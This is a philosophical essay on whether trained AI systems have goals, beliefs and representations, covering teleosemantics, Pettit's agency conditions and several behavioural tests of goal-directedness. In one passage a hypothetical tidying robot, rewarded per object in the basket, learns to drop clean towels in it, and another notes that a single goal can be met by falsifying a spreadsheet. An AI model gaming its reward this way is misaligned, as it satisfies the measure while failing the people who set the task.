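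Step 3 also depends on how the system uses its states. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only once a system is already organised to use such states to guide its behaviour, and takes that organisation for granted. This is a fair criticism of teleosemantics as a complete account of how representation begins, but Pettit's conditions concern this organisation. Teleosemantics can help to settle what the robot's states are about if they register its situation and combine with its goals to guide its behaviour, but no history of training can make up for the lack of that organisation.

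### Is gradient descent selection?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which the weights evolve under pressure to reduce the loss, a measure of error. But the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't look much like selection. It adjusts a single network, which has no offspring. A program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it.

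Neuroevolution changes a network's weights at random and tends to keep the changes that reduce the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that when the random changes are small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with some noise.

We can see why in a simple case. Let g be the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and let ε be a random change to the weights, with the same small spread σ in every direction. The change alters the loss by about g·ε, so we keep it if g·ε < 0 and discard it otherwise. Changes at right angles to g cancel out over many attempts. If ε follows a normal distribution, the average step per attempt is

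−(σ/√(2π)) · g/|g|,

which is about 0.4σ straight downhill.

This result helps a teleosemanticist less than it seems to. If history matters, two processes can produce the same network but confer different functions. Gradient descent makes each change because of its predicted effect, before the change has been tried, whereas selection keeps changes that have already worked.

But training repeats the calculation thousands or millions of times, each time on the current network. If a change hurts performance, later steps tend to reverse it. So the final weights are there largely because of how the network performed with similar weights. Shea notes that Dretske's theory doesn't require learning to work by trial and elimination, as natural selection does. And in reinforcement learning, the robot does try things out and either receives a reward or doesn't. Step 2 therefore stands, whether or not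 we call gradient descent "selection".

If the pattern came to steer the robot because driving towards socks led to socks in the basket, while driving towards shadows earned no reward, then the pattern represents socks and is false when a shadow triggers it. But suppose the reward program counted dark shapes in the basket, so that a shadow falling across the basket also earned a point. The reward would then not have trained the robot to treat socks and shadows differently, and "dark patch" would better describe what the pattern represents. To find out what a trained state represents, the engineer may have to examine how the reward was calculated as well as the network.

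The same applies to a network trained only to predict text. Its states have been useful for predicting words, and it takes a further argument to show that they are about anything outside the text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports such an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière. They require that a state carry information about the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information, but they don't think the system needs direct causal contact with the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they hold that training on human feedback strengthens a model's connection to the world, though some models achieve this connection in limited domains without such training.

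### Whose function is it?

Shea accepts that deliberate design gives a system functions, but he doesn't use them to explain where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on what the designer was thinking. Any function that a reward confers might be of this kind, because engineers choose the reward.

Learning can give a system functions that differ from those it got from a designer or evolution. Shea's example is a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction, but it becomes one of the rat's task functions because learning has stabilised it. Similarly, suppose the engineers wanted a tidy room but rewarded the robot for every object in the basket, and the robot learned to take clean towels off a shelf and drop them in. Moving the towels is a failure by the engineers' standard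 but a success by the standard that training established. That second standard would not exist if the robot's functions were only what the engineers intended.

Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that control passes from designers to a system as it learns. His example is a simple learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to move to the same place to block it. The program starts with no information about how the arrows relate to the moves and learns this from rewards for successful blocks. If the attacker used a left arrow to announce a move to the right, the program would learn that instead. The designers chose to reward blocking, but they didn't choose how the program would respond to each arrow.

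Räz concludes that learning is necessary for agency, because a system has to acquire control over what it does. His example supports only the weaker conclusion that learning is one way for a system's responses to become its own. A programmer could have written in the correct response to each arrow, and the program would have blocked the attacker in the same way. Pettit would say that neither version has an outside controller while it plays. He also doesn't require an agent's goals to originate with the agent, so the designers' influence on the reward is no objection to calling the tidying robot an agent.

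### Networks with the wrong history

In a well-known thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks as that person would, but he has no history of selection or learning, so teleosemantics seems to imply that he starts out with no beliefs.

Unlike Swampman, a copy of a trained network can inherit functions from the original, much as an animal's heart inherits its function from earlier hearts. If a company installs the tidying robot's weights in a thousand new robots, each has those weights because they led to success in the original robot.

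A closer parallel would be a program that filled in the weights at random and ended up with the same network. This will never happen, since even for a tiny network of 1,000 weights with 256 possible values each, the chance of hitting a given combination is about 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸. But the case still tests the theory, because the random network would do exactly what the trained one does.

Shea accepts that a simple system of this kind would have no content at first, and argues that this is the right result. He imagines two machines that come into being by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. If content depended only on what a system robustly does, catching an object would be success for Catcher and failure for Misser. If a random event then made Catcher behave just like Misser, we could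 say that it had begun to fail, or that it now succeeded at something else. Shea thinks nothing makes one description correct rather than the other unless Catcher has a history of benefiting from catching.

The history doesn't have to be long. Once Catcher has practised for a while and feedback has tuned its reach, catching is one of its functions and a later change can make it fail. Shea also exempts people from the argument, because a swamp human's conscious states and thoughts might have content from the start. A random network that never learned would need another source of function. Shea mentions that people can give a system a function by co-opting it. The network could acquire one this way if somebody noticed that it tidied rooms and put it to work, but this function would come from the user.

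Millikan and Papineau defend the same verdict on other grounds. Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the human species, since species are lines of descent, so we have no right to extend generalisations about humans to him. Shea replies that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human would, and that Millikan hasn't explained why content should depend on descent when falling does not. Papineau compares the theory to a scientific discovery about what our everyday notion of representation picks out. He thinks we would gain nothing from a notion that also covered swamp creatures, because there aren't any. Shea adds that a notion that didn't require a history would apply far more widely in nature and therefore explain less.

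But history adds nothing to predictions about the random network, which will do whatever the trained robot does in a new kitchen. The trained robot's history explains why its states are so well suited to finding socks, whereas the twin's states are suited to it by luck. Rosa Cao observes that historical theories also fit poorly with scientific practice, since neuroscientists and psychologists freely posit representations in their explanations. A neuroscientist who found a map of a maze in a rat's brain would hardly withdraw the claim on learning that the rat had formed by chance in a swamp.

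Pettit's conditions concern how a system is organised and what it would do, so they give the same result for the trained network and its twin. He can also explain some errors without appealing to history. For example, the robot's errors in glare count as errors because it acts differently in normal light. This explanation doesn't work for the frog, which swallows pellets even in good light and would go on doing so. The frog's behaviour alone may not settle whether it pursues flies or small black things. A history of selection or learning can supply the standard of error that its behaviour doesn't provide.

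### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Butlin accepts Dretske's view that agency requires learning but thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. The network learns to give "panda" a high probability when this pattern occurs, partly because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets all three conditions, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal. It has the function of classifying images, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

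He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. AlexNet's output has no effect on which training image comes next, whereas each of DQN's moves affects the situation it faces next. DQN therefore has to learn to make moves that earn no points themselves but lead to situations where it can score.

It does so by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each move, DQN adjusts its estimate in the direction of

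R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose the tidying robot learned in this way, and that opening a cupboard earned nothing but gave it access to socks worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the robot currently values opening the cupboard at 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way raises it to 2.7. With enough repetitions it approaches 9, and the robot will open the cupboard even if some other action would earn 3 points at once.

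Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs contribute to reward over a whole episode. This makes DQN an agent and excludes AlexNet. It also excludes programs that only plan with a supplied model, because they don't learn, and programs that only learn which slot machine pays best, because their choices don't change the situation. A network that has learned only to predict the next word is not an agent either, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. A reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because past learning still explains what it does.

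The hardest case for Butlin is a robot trained to mimic another. Suppose engineers record everything a reinforcement-trained robot does and use supervised learning to train a second robot to do the same. Butlin denies that the second robot is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to the consequences of its actions. But if both robots open the cupboard to get the socks in the same circumstances, and have the same internal organisation, Pettit has no reason to treat them differently. Shea is also less strict than Butlin about imitation. He notes that behaviour one person copies from another without feedback may still have a function, because cultural evolution stabilised it in the group.

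Butlin's distinction is more useful as a guide to where we are likely to find agents. A robot that learns by acting has to deal with the situations its own mistakes create, such as a sock it has pushed under the sofa. A robot that learns from recordings of a skilled teacher may never see a sock there, and could reproduce the teacher's movements without learning to recover from mistakes. So reinforcement learning puts more direct pressure on a system to pursue the same outcome by different means, though only tests can show whether a particular system has learned to do so.

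### Unity of purpose and real desire

A system could have many states with content and still be poor at pursuing goals. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of AI agency often overlook this. Ascribing goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, as Dennett does, already assumes that the behaviour is coherent to some extent. But if we find goals by identifying real internal states one at a time, nothing guarantees that the states will work together.

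His own example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. She has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, or one action will keep undoing what another achieved. The tidying robot would have the same trouble if it represented both a full basket and a charged battery as goals. It might turn back to the charger whenever it got near a sock and back to the sock whenever it got near the charger, until the battery died, even though each turn made sense on its own. Shea adds that the danger grows as systems become more sophisticated, because they have more ways of pursuing one goal at the expense of another.

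Shea treats unity as a matter of degree, and as one of several respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent. Pettit can easily accept this, because the pattern he describes is in what the whole system does, and he and List already expect an agent's goals to be reasonably consistent. Under Shea's requirement, however, a researcher who has found what look like goals inside a network still has to show how they combine.

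*Desire homuncularism* requires much more. It takes up a suggestion Dennett made late in his career, that genuine minds consist of parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency. On this view, having a function, as a hammer or a thermostat does, is not enough for representation, and real desires have to be built out of simpler desires. A volunteer club's goals come from what its members want, so they change when the members do. A corporation, by contrast, can replace an employee and go on seeking profit. Its single goal is also easier to satisfy falsely, for example by altering the numbers in a spreadsheet, whereas deceiving the club would require deceiving each member. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo has a complex model of the game, but its goal is said to be as "thin" as a thermostat's.

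The point about false satisfaction is a good one. If only a signal from a sensor in the basket stops the tidying robot, it is hard to say whether its goal is a full basket or the signal. But several independent checks, such as a camera, a scale and a count of the objects left on the floor, would tie the goal more firmly to the basket, and none of them would have to care about anything. Having parts that care may be relevant to whether a system has interests that others should respect. But it does not seem necessary for having a goal in Pettit's sense, and requiring it would rule out his bottle-righting robot.

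### The thermostat again

De Souza Filho argues in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* that ordinary teleosemantics counts too many states as intentional. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from light because this helped its ancestors to survive, and an internal state guides its direction. On the teleosemantic account, that is enough for the state to represent light. Millikan accepts results of this kind, and says that such states have intentionality "in the sort of way that zero is a number". De Souza Filho proposes to exclude them by also requiring a constancy mechanism, which keeps a state the same while the external feature is present, even though sensory stimulation varies.

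Proponents of teleosemantics can deny that a thermostat has content of its own, because its parts get their functions from its designers. Dretske similarly denies it because the thermostat never learned anything. Butlin and Räz also require learning. But Pettit's bottle-righting robot would lack content of its own for the same reason if its builders programmed everything in advance, so this can't be Pettit's reason for excluding the thermostat.

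Shea comes much closer to Pettit. An ordinary thermostat has a function by design, but it lacks robustness in Shea's sense because it responds to only one kind of input. Readings of 19.5 and 20.5 degrees don't count as different inputs if the mechanism treats them alike. Shea says the same of a plant that closes its flowers in the evening in response to temperature alone. If the plant also responds to the fading light, closing its flowers becomes a very simple task function, and some of its internal states may represent the time of day. This resembles Bennett's requirement that no single mechanism account for the behaviour, and has something in common with Pettit's argument from variable realization. However, Shea deliberately doesn't require a system to have more than one means of reaching its goal. The thermostat with five different sensors could therefore have representations on Shea's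 theory and still fail Pettit's later test of flexibility.

A thermostat that learns shows how much the two approaches differ. Suppose a program can switch a boiler on or off, and it loses points whenever the room is away from 68 degrees and a point each time it switches. Through reinforcement learning, it learns to switch the boiler on at 66 degrees and off at 70. It has learned to allow small deviations now to avoid frequent switching later, so it meets Dretske's conditions and apparently Butlin's too. But this is exactly the rule that Bennett's thermostat follows. By Pettit's standards, the program is no more an agent than an ordinary thermostat, because one simple mechanism still explains everything it does.

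## How beliefs and desires are ascribed to a policy

A small robot in a corridor rolls right, towards a lamp. Two explanations fit this movement equally well. The robot may want to reach the lamp and believe that it is on the right, or it may want to get away from the lamp and believe that it is on the left. An observer needs a way to choose between such explanations before she can credit a trained policy with any particular belief or desire.

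### Stalnaker's paired definitions

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in 1984. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his definitions, which come to this:

1. A system desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if its beliefs were true.
2. A system believes that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

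These definitions suit Pettit's broad use of "belief" and "desire" because they mention only what a system is disposed to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on such a view even a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

Each definition presupposes the other. If we know that the robot wants the lamp, we can infer from its move to the right where it believes the lamp is, and if we know where it believes the lamp is, we can infer what it wants. Its behaviour alone supports only the combination of belief and desire, and the opposite combination predicts the same behaviour: a robot that wanted to avoid the lamp and believed it was on the left would also move right.

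Stalnaker added a causal condition to address this problem. Roughly, a state is the belief that P only if, in favourable conditions, the system would be in that state only because P is true. If the state that sends the robot right occurs because the lamp is on the right, then the robot believes that the lamp is on the right, so it wants to reach the lamp. Pettit's demand that representations fit the evidence has much the same effect. Both conditions assume that the system is mostly right about its surroundings, which is sensible but unproven for a policy that copes well with them.

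### Every policy maximises something

A causal condition on belief doesn't stop an observer from inventing goals. For any policy π, let h be what the system has observed so far, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The policy maximises u perfectly, whatever it does. A stone that lies still likewise maximises a utility function that rewards lying still.

This trivial-utility objection defeats any definition of an agent as simply a system that maximises a utility function. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, notes that because any behaviour can be viewed as optimising some goal, we need outside constraints to pick out the system's actual goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, mention two such constraints. We can define utility only over things other than the system's own actions, such as where objects end up,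 or we can penalise complicated utility functions.

Pettit's notion of a goal already includes something like the first constraint, because a goal is a condition that the system acts to bring about when it does not hold. "Doing whatever π does" always holds, so the system never has to bring it about. "Staying where it is" stops holding when someone moves the stone, but the stone does nothing to return.

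### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a reward function from a system's behaviour, usually assuming that the system is good at maximising it. Even if the system maximises it perfectly, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Suppose we change a robot's reward so that it gains 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 5 whenever it leaves. If every run starts and ends in the hall, the gains and losses cancel, and the best route stays the same. More generally, let Φ assign any number to each state, and let γ be the discount on later rewards. Then the rewards r and

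r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

lead to the same optimal behaviour, where s is the state before an action and s′ the state after it. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the robot does.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, if a system chooses better actions more often than worse ones but not always, its behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward only up to such a function Φ. Equivalently, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that whatever value an observer assumes each state has for the system, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour.

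Changing the environment removes much of this ambiguity. In a building where a button always opens the kitchen door, a reward for pressing the button and a reward for entering the kitchen may produce the same behaviour. If an engineer connects the button to another door, the two rewards produce different behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can freely choose what each action leads to can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, with few experiments. The observer may not need that much control. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which watching two or more experts with the same reward, but in different environments or with different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant.

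*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes which rewards remain possible under given assumptions, whereas researchers often add assumptions until only one reward is left. Reporting the remaining possibilities is more honest. If the evidence shows only that a robot pursues either the button or the kitchen, we should report both as possible goals.

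All these methods infer a system's desires by assuming that it has correct beliefs about what its actions lead to. We can also assume the desires and infer the beliefs. Suppose we know that a robot wants as many socks as possible. It can take a visible pile of n socks or try a cupboard that contains four socks but may be locked. If it prefers the cupboard when n is 2 and the pile when n is 3, it acts as if the chance that the cupboard is open lies between 2/4 and 3/4. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses a similar idea on a larger scale. Its algorithm mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions, finds the proportion at which the agent switches its choice, and builds a causal model of the environment from such switching points.

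### When the system may be irrational

Real systems make mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know how rational a system is faces a much worse ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a policy as

π = p(R),

where R is a reward function and the "planner" p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the system's biases. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy. Applied to the tidying robot, at least four pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

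- The robot wants a clear floor and plans fairly well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for each action that π prescribes, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants a littered floor, and its planner reliably does the opposite of what would serve that desire.

Watching the robot in more environments doesn't help, because each pair gives the same policy everywhere.

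Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem either, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into a planner that ignores its reward. So the pair on which the robot wants nothing needs a program at most slightly longer than the simplest fitting pair does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few more lines, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the robot loves tidy floors or hates them. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since any pair could be the shortest in a sufficiently contrived one.

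Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer desires from behaviour, we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. People often agree about one another's desires and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Stalnaker's definitions and Pettit's conditions already contain an assumption of this kind, that a system acts suitably given its beliefs. If a robot reliably clears floors and isn't mistaken about what it is doing, it doesn't desire litter in Stalnaker's sense, so the reversed pair isn't a rival account of its desires. The pair on which the robot wants nothing is a more serious rival, because it treats the robot as a mere mechanism. But calling all of π a "planner" doesn't show that it is one. If the shortest program for π stores a map of the room and searches for ways to clear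 the floor, the so-called planner still contains the goal.

The result does make systematic failures hard to interpret. Suppose the robot never collects socks from under the bed. It may not want those socks, or it may want them and fail to see them. Datteri observes that crediting a robot with beliefs and desires differs from expecting it to act rationally on them, so an observer might accept either explanation. Pettit's requirement of systematic perturbability helps to choose between them. If the robot collects the socks once someone puts a light under the bed, darkness was probably an interfering factor. If it still ignores them but collects socks from under the sofa, we have some reason to think that its goal excludes them.

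### Agent or device

Instead of looking for the right goal straight away, we could first ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of this kind. They describe a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. The calculation has three steps:

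1. List the possible devices and average the probabilities that they give to the observed behaviour. Call the result M_d.
2. List the possible goals and error rates, work out the best actions for each goal, and average in the same way. Call the result M_g.
3. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the result favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because no simple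 rule would have got it there.

The answer depends heavily on the lists. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if agents could switch goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if agents had to keep one goal throughout.

The robot in the corridor makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose we have two hypotheses that we consider equally likely at first. The robot may be a device that moves right with probability 0.95 wherever the lamp is, or an agent that moves towards the lamp with probability 0.9. We put the lamp on the right and the robot moves right ten times. The probabilities of this behaviour are

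device: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
agent: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so the trials favour the device by about 1.7 to 1. Then we put the lamp on the left, and the robot moves left five times:

device: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003
agent: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

These five trials favour the agent hypothesis by about 1.9 million to 1. With all fifteen trials, the odds are about 1.1 million to 1 in its favour. The first ten trials provided little evidence because both hypotheses predicted their results. The five trials in a different situation provided far more, which is a good reason for Pettit to insist on varied circumstances.

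However, we have ruled out only one device. Another device, which turns towards whichever side has the lamp and has the same error rate, would fit all fifteen trials exactly as well as the agent. We could tell the two apart by putting a wall with a gap at one side in front of the lamp. A robot that only turns towards the lamp will push against the wall, while one that seeks the lamp should go round through the gap.

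"Seeks the lamp" and "seeks brightness" also remain exactly tied, because the lamp was the brightest thing in the corridor in every trial. More trials of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Suppose we now put the lamp at one end and a brighter window at the other, and the robot goes to the lamp in all five of five trials. Each of these results has probability 0.9 if the robot seeks the lamp and 0.1 if it seeks brightness, so the odds for the lamp are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1.

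We could also break the tie by favouring simpler goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes weighting each goal by 2^(−λl), where l is the length of the goal's description in bits and λ sets how much length matters. If λ is 1 and "brightness" takes three bits fewer than "lamp", brightness starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. But a language with a short word for lamps and none for brightness would reverse this, so the advantage, unlike the result of the window experiment, isn't evidence about the robot.

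Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Partly because such distinctions can always be made finer, they conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They are right that no finite set of trials settles every such question, but an observer who can't tell which of these the mouse wants can still have excellent evidence that it isn't wandering at random.

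Orseau and colleagues' test comes closest of the four in this section to Pettit's purposive-representational pattern. It also resembles Bennett's unity condition, since describing a system as an agent has to do better than describing it with a mechanical rule. But the test covers only observed behaviour, whereas Pettit's pattern includes what the system would do in other situations. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. By contrast, they think there is a strong case for describing AlphaGo's policy network in intentional terms, even when it responds without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

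### If actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system actually does could count an accident as agency, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. This example is only a weak objection to Orseau and colleagues' test, because "it stays put" is a very short rule for a rock. But when a system makes only one choice between two options, neither description can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.

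Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They imagine a mouse between two squares on slippery ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets it the cheese with probability

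0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left with probability 0.3. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left.

The full test uses experiments of this kind to find both the decision and the goal:

1. Change how one part of the situation works, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and see whether it adopts a different rule for choosing.
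2. Make its choices ineffective. If it no longer responds to the change, it was responding because of what its choices bring about.
3. Cut the link between the part that changed and everything that depends on it. If the system still responds, it values that part for itself.

If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so the mouse's position matters only as a means. The mouse would keep responding to changes in the cheese's location even if nothing further depended on getting the cheese.

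We can try this on the robot in the corridor by swapping its motor wires, so that the command to go right sends it left. The robot passes if it soon reverses its commands and reaches the lamp, and fails if it keeps driving away.

The test captures Pettit's idea that behaviour should depend on goals and representations together, and that an agent should change its means when necessary. But it is stricter than his account. Pettit doesn't suggest that the bottle-righting robot he describes could cope with swapped wires, and many animals would struggle with a similar change to their nerves.

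A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They likewise count the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning as part of an agent, but say the finished policy generally isn't an agent by itself, because its parameters no longer change.

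Treating a system and its engineers together as the agent helps trace where the system's goals came from, but it doesn't show whether the system itself is an agent. Even a thermostat would pass that test, because its engineers are agents. A policy with fixed parameters can also sometimes adapt, since it can take its whole history of observations as input. A robot could detect that its last three commands had the wrong effect and reverse the fourth. Whether a trained policy can do this depends on what it learned.

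### Predictive gain

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the causal test because an experimenter has to label the parts of the model by hand, and because it gives only a yes or no. They measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, they assume that a system with utility function U takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to

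exp(β × expected U of a in s).

If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and if β is very large it almost always takes the best action. The score is the average of

ln(predicted probability of the actual action) − ln(1/n),

for whichever β predicts best. In their example, a mouse that moves towards cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, and a mouse that always does so scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

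The lamp-seeking robot moves towards the lamp with probability 0.9, so it scores about 0.37. If the lamp is equally often on each side, the device that nearly always moves right scores 0, because knowing where the lamp is doesn't help to predict the device's movement. But a score's reliability depends on the range of situations used to calculate it. If the lamp is always on the right, the device scores 0.49, which is higher than the lamp-seeker's score.

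The score also depends on the choice of variables. If we allow utility functions over actions, every policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness by the text it produces. A system that always moves away from the lamp scores as highly as one that always moves towards it, since both are unlikely to be accidents. That is reasonable for a measure of goal-directedness in general, but a high score doesn't show whether the system is pursuing an outcome or avoiding it.

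MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area, even an agent with an optimal policy scored lower, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. But its score stayed high when they let the method search for the best-fitting goal. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so this narrower goal predicted its path better than the official one.

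The measure captures the reliability of Pettit's pattern, and also its contextual resilience if the situations vary enough. But it doesn't exclude thermostats. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm gets the maximum score for the goal of a comfortable room. This is because the measure compares the goal only with random guessing, and not with the simple rule that also predicts the thermostat's behavior perfectly.

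### What an action is meant to bring about

None of these methods separates what a system is trying to do from its predictable side effects. For example, the robot in the corridor reaches the lamp and also warms its wheels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell such effects apart. Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

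Suppose reaching the lamp is worth 1 to the robot and driving there subtracts 0.1. Driving is then worth 0.9 and staying put is worth 0. If someone were going to bring the lamp over regardless, staying put would be worth 1, more than driving, so the robot intends to reach the lamp. It doesn't intend to warm its wheels, because staying put would still be worth 0 if someone were going to warm them regardless.

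Sometimes a system has several reasons for an action, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, but who would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these aims. They therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, but require the set to be as small as possible. This leaves out side effects such as Alice ending up on the charity's mailing list, since guaranteeing that outcome makes no difference to whether she would keep her money. The definition also counts necessary steps as intended. A robot that has to grind beans to make coffee intends to grind them, because it would skip that step if it already had ground coffee.

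This definition depends on the system's own model of the world, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural version, which tests whether the system changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would choose the best policy under every change to its environment and would depart from its usual policy only when it gained by doing so.

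The second version gives us another way to tell whether the robot wants the lamp or brightness. We can turn up the ceiling lights until the whole corridor is equally bright. If the robot still drives to the lamp, brightness wasn't its reason. But the test works only if the change doesn't affect what the robot can detect. Stronger ceiling lights might dazzle its camera, and it would then stop even if it wanted the lamp.

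Ward and colleagues' definition closely matches the first item on the checklist, since a system with a goal should stop acting once the condition holds. Whether a thermostat meets the definition depends on what we count as a change of policy. If the afternoon sun is going to keep the room warm, the thermostat leaves the heating off, so its actions change but its rule stays the same. It therefore intends the room to be warm if a change in actions is enough, but intends nothing if the rule itself has to change. Ward and colleagues admit that the behavioural version of their definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as rational. A thermostat that keeps calling for heat when it is connected to a cooler is hard to model as rational, so this version suits it poorly.

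### Looking for the beliefs inside

All four tests use only behaviour, so they can't establish everything that Pettit requires. Block's look-up tree could contain a suitable response to every lamp position, wall and swapped wire, and no behavioural experiment would reveal that its responses were stored separately. Behaviour also can't always show whether a failure came from a false belief or a different desire.

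Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They had a language model move one square at a time towards a goal on a grid, and trained small classifiers, or probes, to read its position and the goal's location from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. An observer can therefore compare a move with where the map places the goal as well as with where the goal is. If the model heads for the wrong square and its map places the goal there, the mistake is in its representation of the goal's location.

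On grids with a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went towards the key. It may have had some tendency to collect keys, or it may have wrongly registered that it would need one. Either would produce the same detour. Probing whether the model registers a locked door could help to distinguish them, and changing that internal state would be a stronger test. If the model stopped going for the key when researchers removed that state, the detour would have come from a false belief.

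## Trained game-playing and robot-control systems

A hypothetical program moves a counter towards a target on a 10-by-10 grid, and anyone can move the target at any time. The program stores one move (up, down, left or right) for every arrangement of the counter and target on different squares, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. It learns these entries through reinforcement learning, by trying moves, earning a point whenever the counter reaches the target, and revising the entries until each one brings the counter closer.

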